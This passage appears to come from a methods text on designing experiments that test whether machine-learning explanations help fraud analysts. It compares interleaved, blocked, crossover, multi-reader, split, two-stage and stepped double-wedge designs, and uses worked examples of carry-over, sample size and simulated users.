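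Interleaving works for testing hypotheses about single decisions, but fails when earlier explanations affect later decisions. It also makes analysts switch between two screens all day, which they would not do after a rollout. Analysts who don't know whether to expect an explanation may lose time looking for one that isn't there, which would make the score-only arm look slower than it is.

### Blocks of cases or days

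The merchant can reduce the switching by randomising whole blocks, such as batches of 50 transactions or entire days. The other six decision-level trials in the review did this. In the simplest version, everyone sees explanations on some days and no one does on the others, so colleagues who talk to each other are at least in the same arm.

Blocks also let the merchant discard the decisions made just after a switch. If only the last ten transactions influence an analyst, leaving out the first ten of every 50 removes the carry-over but loses a fifth of the data. This does not remove the effect of lasting learning. If Ana learned last week that mismatched addresses are suspicious, she will still know it at the end of the block.

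The main drawback is that the sample now consists of days. Three analysts who each judge 50 transactions a day for 20 days produce 3,000 decisions, but a gang of fraudsters that strikes on one day with explanations can make the explanation arm look worse. Even if only 1% of the variation in outcomes is between days, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.01 ≈ 2.5, so the 3,000 decisions carry about as much information as 1,200 independent ones. Pairing similar days helps, for instance by showing explanations on one of every two Mondays.

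A study with very few days cannot reach significance. There are only 20 ways to choose three explained days out of six, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With four out of eight, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

Alternatively, the merchant can draw a separate list of days for each analyst. A bad day will then usually affect both arms, but analysts with explanations will sit next to colleagues without them.

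### Crossover with a washout period

In a crossover, every analyst works in one arm and then the other, for perhaps a month each. To counterbalance the order, half of the analysts, chosen at random, start with explanations and the other half with the score alone. A washout period between the two months is supposed to let the effects of the first arm fade.

A month is long enough for analysts to get used to an arm and receive feedback, which an interleaved study cannot offer. Each analyst still serves as his or her own comparison. Let e be the effect of explanations, p the improvement that everybody makes between the first month and the second, and c the carry-over from a month with explanations into a later month without them. The difference between an analyst's two months (explanations minus score alone) is then

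explanations first: e − p − c

explanations second: e + p

average of the two orders: e − c/2

Suppose the effect of explanations (e) is 3 points, general improvement (p) is 4 and carry-over (c) is 2. Analysts who start with explanations then seem to do 3 points worse with them, and analysts who start without them seem to do 7 points better with them. The average is 2 points, 1 below the true effect, because counterbalancing removes the general improvement but only halves the carry-over.

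The washout period has to remove any remaining carryover, but it works only for effects that fade, such as a habit of glancing at a list that is no longer there. Analysts who have learned to spot fraud don't lose that skill in two weeks, so a crossover is a poor test of training or lasting skill.

The merchant can check for carry-over by adding up each analyst's two monthly results and comparing the totals between the two groups, which should differ only by c. But this check compares different people, so it is as imprecise as a user-level study, and a merchant with few analysts will learn little from it. If the merchant suspects a large carry-over, it can use only the first month's results, which form an ordinary user-level study.

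Dropouts can also leave the two orders with unequal numbers of people. In the anaesthesiology crossover, three of the doctors who finished had followed one order and two had followed the other. A plain average over five people split this way leaves a fifth of the general improvement in the estimate. Averaging within each order first, and then across the two orders, removes it.

### Multi-reader multi-case studies

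Researchers in medical imaging often use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which every reader judges every case. In the fully crossed version, each reader judges each case in both arms, weeks apart. In Yu and colleagues' study, 33 radiologists did this with 60 cases.

The merchant could take 500 past transactions with known outcomes and show explanations on a random half of them. After several weeks, the analysts would judge the same 500 in a new order, with explanations on the other half. Each transaction is then compared with itself, so both arms contain the same hard transactions. If r is the correlation between an analyst's two results on the same transaction, the case-level variance of the difference between arms is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.6, 500 transactions judged twice are as informative as 1,250 different transactions in each arm.

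The design also separates differences between readers from differences between transactions. If Ana scores lower than Ben, it is not because she had harder transactions. With enough readers, researchers can estimate how much readers differ, how much transactions differ, and how far the result should extend to new readers and transactions.

A fully crossed design uses up expert time because every analyst judges every transaction twice. If three analysts can each make 1,000 judgements, they cover only 500 transactions, of which about 75 are fraudulent at the merchant's usual rate. If they divided the transactions among themselves and judged each one once, they would cover 3,000, including about 450 frauds. The repetition is often worthwhile in medicine because cases with a confirmed diagnosis are scarce, but a merchant with years of settled orders seldom lacks confirmed cases.

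The design fails when readers remember cases. If Ana recognises an odd order and recalls its explanation, her second judgement is no longer unassisted. A washout period works better here than in an ordinary crossover, because people forget individual cases sooner than general lessons. Some studies, including the one with neurosurgeons, always put the assisted reading last, which confounds practice with assistance.

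### Training by user, explanations by transaction

A split design randomises two things, each at the level that suits it. Suppose the merchant has 30 analysts and wants to know whether a course on reading explanations makes the explanations more useful. It sends 15 analysts, chosen at random, on the course. Afterwards, all 30 judge a series of transactions, with explanations shown for a randomly chosen half.

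| | Score alone | Score and explanation | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 80% | 81% | +1 |
| Trained | 82% | 86% | +4 |

The course raises the gain from an explanation by 3 points, from 1 to 4. It also raises average accuracy, by 2 points without explanations and 5 with them. The design measures the extra gain more precisely than the average effect of the course because it first calculates each analyst's own gain from explanations. Suppose 30 analysts each judge 167 transactions per arm, and the standard deviation across analysts is 8 points for accuracy and 3 points for the gain from explanations. The standard errors are then about 2 points for the extra gain and 3 for the average effect of the course, so even the 3-point extra gain would not be statistically significant.

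The same design works for interfaces. The merchant can assign each analyst to one of two screen layouts for the whole study and still randomise explanations by transaction. The sepsis experiment had a similar structure.

A split design can underestimate how much training increases the benefit of explanations. If trained analysts apply what they learn from explained transactions to unexplained ones, their performance improves on both, and the difference between the two shrinks. Trained analysts may also pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues. The sample size for estimating the effect of training is the 30 analysts, not the roughly 10,000 decisions they make.

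### A different share for each user

Two-stage designs address carry-over by varying the amount of exposure within the experiment. Raji and Liu explain that researchers use these designs where helping one person can affect another. For example, they might help a large share of job seekers in some labour markets and a small share in others, choosing at random who gets help within each market. Raji and Liu note that few researchers have applied the idea to decision support, where each decision-maker would take the place of a labour market.

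The merchant would first draw a share for each analyst and then pick that share of the analyst's transactions at random. The next table is based on the invented percentages from the four-group example and the assumption that accuracy changes linearly with the share.

| Share explained | Correct with explanation | Correct without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 80% | – |
| 25% | 79.25% | 80.25% | −1 |
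| 50% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0 |
| 75% | 81.75% | 80.75% | +1 |
| 100% | 83% | – | – |

A study that explained half of the transactions to every analyst would find no effect. The two-stage design would show that explanations work better for analysts who see them often, and that analysts also improve slightly on transactions without explanations. Comparing the groups at 0% and 100% gives the global effect of 3 points.

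Fitting a straight line assumes that behaviour changes steadily as the share of cases with scores rises. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge ignores scores until 60% of cases have one. Such a judge would behave identically at 0%, 25% and 50%, then change abruptly at 60%. The merchant should therefore look at each group separately before fitting a line.

The comparison between groups also needs many analysts. Suppose analysts' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points. With 30 analysts, six at each share, the standard error of the global effect would be about 4.6 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Having analysts work with the score alone for a few weeks before the study would help, because the merchant could then compare how much each analyst's accuracy changes.

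### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose the stepped double wedge, which, unlike these designs, separates first use, long use and withdrawal at each stage of a study. It extends the stepped wedge trial, already familiar in hospitals, in which everyone starts without a tool and groups receive it at staggered times. The double wedge adds groups that start with the tool and lose it at staggered times, as well as people who always or never have it.

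Here is the schedule for five periods, with E for score plus explanation and S for the score alone.

| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | E | E | E | E | E |
| Stop in 5 | E | E | E | E | S |
| Stop in 4 | E | E | E | S | S |
| Stop in 3 | E | E | S | S | S |
| Stop in 2 | E | S | S | S | S |
| Start in 2 | S | E | E | E | E |
| Start in 3 | S | S | E | E | E |
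| Start in 4 | S | S | S | E | E |
| Start in 5 | S | S | S | S | E |
| Never | S | S | S | S | S |

Each effect is a difference between two sets of groups in the same period. In period 3 the comparisons are:

| Effect | Average of these groups | Minus the average of these |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always, Stop in 4, Stop in 5 | Never, Start in 4, Start in 5 |
| Immediate | Start in 3 | Never, Start in 4, Start in 5 |
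| Habituation | Always, Stop in 4, Stop in 5 | Start in 3 |
| Skilling | Stop in 3 | Never, Start in 4, Start in 5 |

In period 3, people who will stop in period 4 or 5 count as always assisted, because their history so far is the same. This assumes nobody anticipates a change. An analyst who knows explanations will disappear next week might take notes, so the merchant should not announce individual schedules.

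The design needs at least ten users because it has ten groups: one always assisted, one never assisted, four that start assistance in periods 2 to 5 and four that stop in periods 2 to 5. With T periods there are 2 + 2(T − 1) = 2T groups. With only one user per group, however, the estimate of the immediate effect in period 3 would depend on a single analyst, and nobody could separate that analyst's peculiarities from the effect of the explanation.

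Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many people to put in each group. Their minimax version minimises the largest possible total squared error of the four estimates. For five periods, their formula puts about 15% of people in the group that never has assistance and 12% in the group that always has it. Each starting group gets 10 to 12% and each stopping group 7 to 9%. The "never" group is the largest because it is the baseline for three of the four effects. If group sizes are rounded down to whole people, this version needs at least 15 users.

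In their mathematics, each person makes one decision per period. A merchant could not do this with 150 transactions per analyst, because it would need 300 groups, so it would have to use longer periods, such as two weeks. The "immediate" effect would then be the effect over the first two weeks of use, including whatever analysts learn in that time.

The software has to store each user's schedule and track the user's place in it. If colleagues influence each other, the study has to assign schedules to whole teams instead of individual users, and it needs at least ten teams.

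### When the wedge is more accurate

Measuring four effects leaves fewer users to estimate each one. With equal groups, all users contribute to the estimate of the global effect in period 1, but only 60% do in period 3 and 20% in period 5. When users are few or only the global effect matters, Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend considering the simpler design, in which half of the users always have assistance and half never do.

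Against randomising decisions, the wedge trades bias for random error. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs and compared their total error in estimating the global effect, averaged over the study:

total error² = bias² + variance

The table gives the approximate number of users above which the wedge had the smaller total error. A carry-over of 0.1 again means a shift of up to 10 percentage points in people's agreement with the algorithm.

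| Size of carry-over | Automation bias | Calibrated reliance | Alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | 1,247 | Never in the simulated range |
| 0.1 | 833 | 260 | Never in the simulated range |
| 0.2 | 175 | Smaller error at every size simulated | 5,827 |

More users reduce the variance of both designs but leave the bias of the decision-level design unchanged, so the wedge eventually has the lower mean squared error. Halving the carry-over halves that bias and quarters its square, so the threshold rises more than fourfold from one row to the row above. Thresholds are lower for calibrated reliance, where the same carry-over causes more bias, and higher for alert fatigue, where it causes less.

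These numbers depend on the simulation's settings, such as the number of decisions per person and how much people differ, so a merchant should not use them as recruitment targets. Under automation bias, the wedge had an advantage only with at least about 19 decisions per person when the carry-over was 0.1, and at least about 4 when it was 0.2. Under calibrated reliance with a carry-over of 0.1, the wedge lost its advantage when the standard deviation of people's initial agreement with the algorithm exceeded about 24 percentage points.

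A merchant also won't know its carry-over in advance, and with 300 users and automation bias, the wedge is the better choice if carry-over is 0.2 but not if it is 0.1. A stronger reason to choose the wedge is that a decision-level study cannot estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions.

### Simulated users as a screen

Every additional arm uses expert time, so it helps to discard weak explanations before the experts see them. One way to do this is to train a machine-learning model on the information a participant would see and check how well it makes the decision. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried this on the data from the 2024 fraud experiment.

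One simulated user was trained for each explainer, and one for the fraud score without an explanation. Each was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on the 500 that the analysts had judged in the matching arm. Its inputs were all 112 features of the transaction, the fraud score and, where there was one, the explanation. The table shows regret, so lower is better. The first column is for the merchant's fraud model deciding by itself.

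| Transactions from this arm | Fraud model | Simulated user | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

(The analysts' 9.2% with the score alone is slightly above the original 8.9%, possibly because of differences in data processing.)

No explainer gave the simulated users a significant advantage over the score alone, which matches the result for the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence that simulated users can help select explanations before a user study. The evidence is weak because the samples were so small that almost any true difference could have gone undetected. The 90% interval for the simulated user with the score alone runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, and all four simulated results fall within it.

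The fraud model never saw an explanation, yet its results in the first column put the four arms in the same order as the simulated users' results. The differences between simulated users may therefore come from the transactions in each arm rather than from the explanations. LIME did worst in all three columns, perhaps because its 500 transactions were the hardest. Simulated users have no memory of earlier cases, so a researcher who uses them to screen explainers can avoid this problem by testing every explainer on the same transactions.

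The simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions only moderately well (AUC 0.68 to 0.73), about as well as the fraud score alone (0.70 to 0.73). Simulated users also cannot show whether an explanation slows people down, which was the clearest effect of explanations in the real experiment.

A null result from a simulated user isn't a conclusive reason to drop an explanation. The explanation is computed from the transaction and the fraud model, so a program that can read all 112 features may gain little from a summary that would help a busy analyst. Martin and colleagues partly addressed this by showing the simulated user only the score and explanation. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%), but rose to 9.7% with TreeSHAP and 15.2% with LIME. LIME's six features evidently left out more of the useful information. This comparison is fairer because each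 explainer was tested on the same transactions with and without the full data. A merchant could reasonably use it to decide which single explainer to give its analysts.

### A choice for 3, 30 and 300 experts

The table applies these designs to the merchant's question. In each case the study compares the score alone with one explainer.

| Experts | Hypothesis | Design | Claim allowed if the result supports it |
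|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | An explanation changes how fast or how accurately these analysts decide a transaction | Interleaved transactions | Explanations shown on half of transactions had this effect on these three people |
| 30 | An explanation has such an effect on fraud analysts in general, and training increases its benefit | Split: training by analyst, explanations by transaction | Occasional explanations have this average effect on analysts like those recruited, and training changes it by this much |
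| 300 | Analysts decide better after ten weeks of constant explanations and no worse once they lose them | Four groups: always, never, start in the last period, stop in the last period | Ten weeks of constant use has this effect on analysts like those recruited, and withdrawal has that one |

With three analysts, the merchant should divide its decisions between two arms. The 2024 fraud experiment divided 3,500 decisions among seven arms. Two arms of 1,750 would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of about 4 percentage points, compared with 7 for arms of 500. If the time per decision has a standard deviation of 100 seconds, the two-arm study could also detect a difference of about 10 seconds. Each analyst's gain in accuracy would have a margin of error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the merchant could also notice if one analyst responded very differently from the others.

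A study with 30 analysts, each judging 167 transactions per arm, could detect an average effect of about 3 points in accuracy or 8 seconds in time, and the result would extend to similar analysts. This assumes that the effect varies between analysts with standard deviations of 3 points and 10 seconds. The study could reliably detect an effect of the training only if it changed the gain in accuracy by more than 5 points. Thirty analysts are too few to answer the long-run question, because comparing 15 who always see explanations with 15 who see none would reliably detect only differences of at least 8 or 9 points.

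With 300 analysts, the merchant (or more likely a group of merchants) could run the full stepped double wedge, but most of its groups are there to measure the effects in every period. If only the effects at the end matter, four groups of 75 are enough. For the first four two-week periods, half of the analysts have explanations and half don't, so all 300 contribute to the estimate of the global effect. In the last period, one group gets explanations for the first time and another loses them.

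If each analyst judges 100 transactions per period, this version could detect a global effect of about 3 points in each of the first four periods, and any of the four effects in the last period if it is about 4 points. With the minimax group sizes, the smallest global effect that the full wedge could detect in the last period would be almost 6 points. But the full wedge would be the better choice if the merchants wanted to know how soon a loss of skill appears, because only it withdraws explanations after two, four, six and eight weeks.
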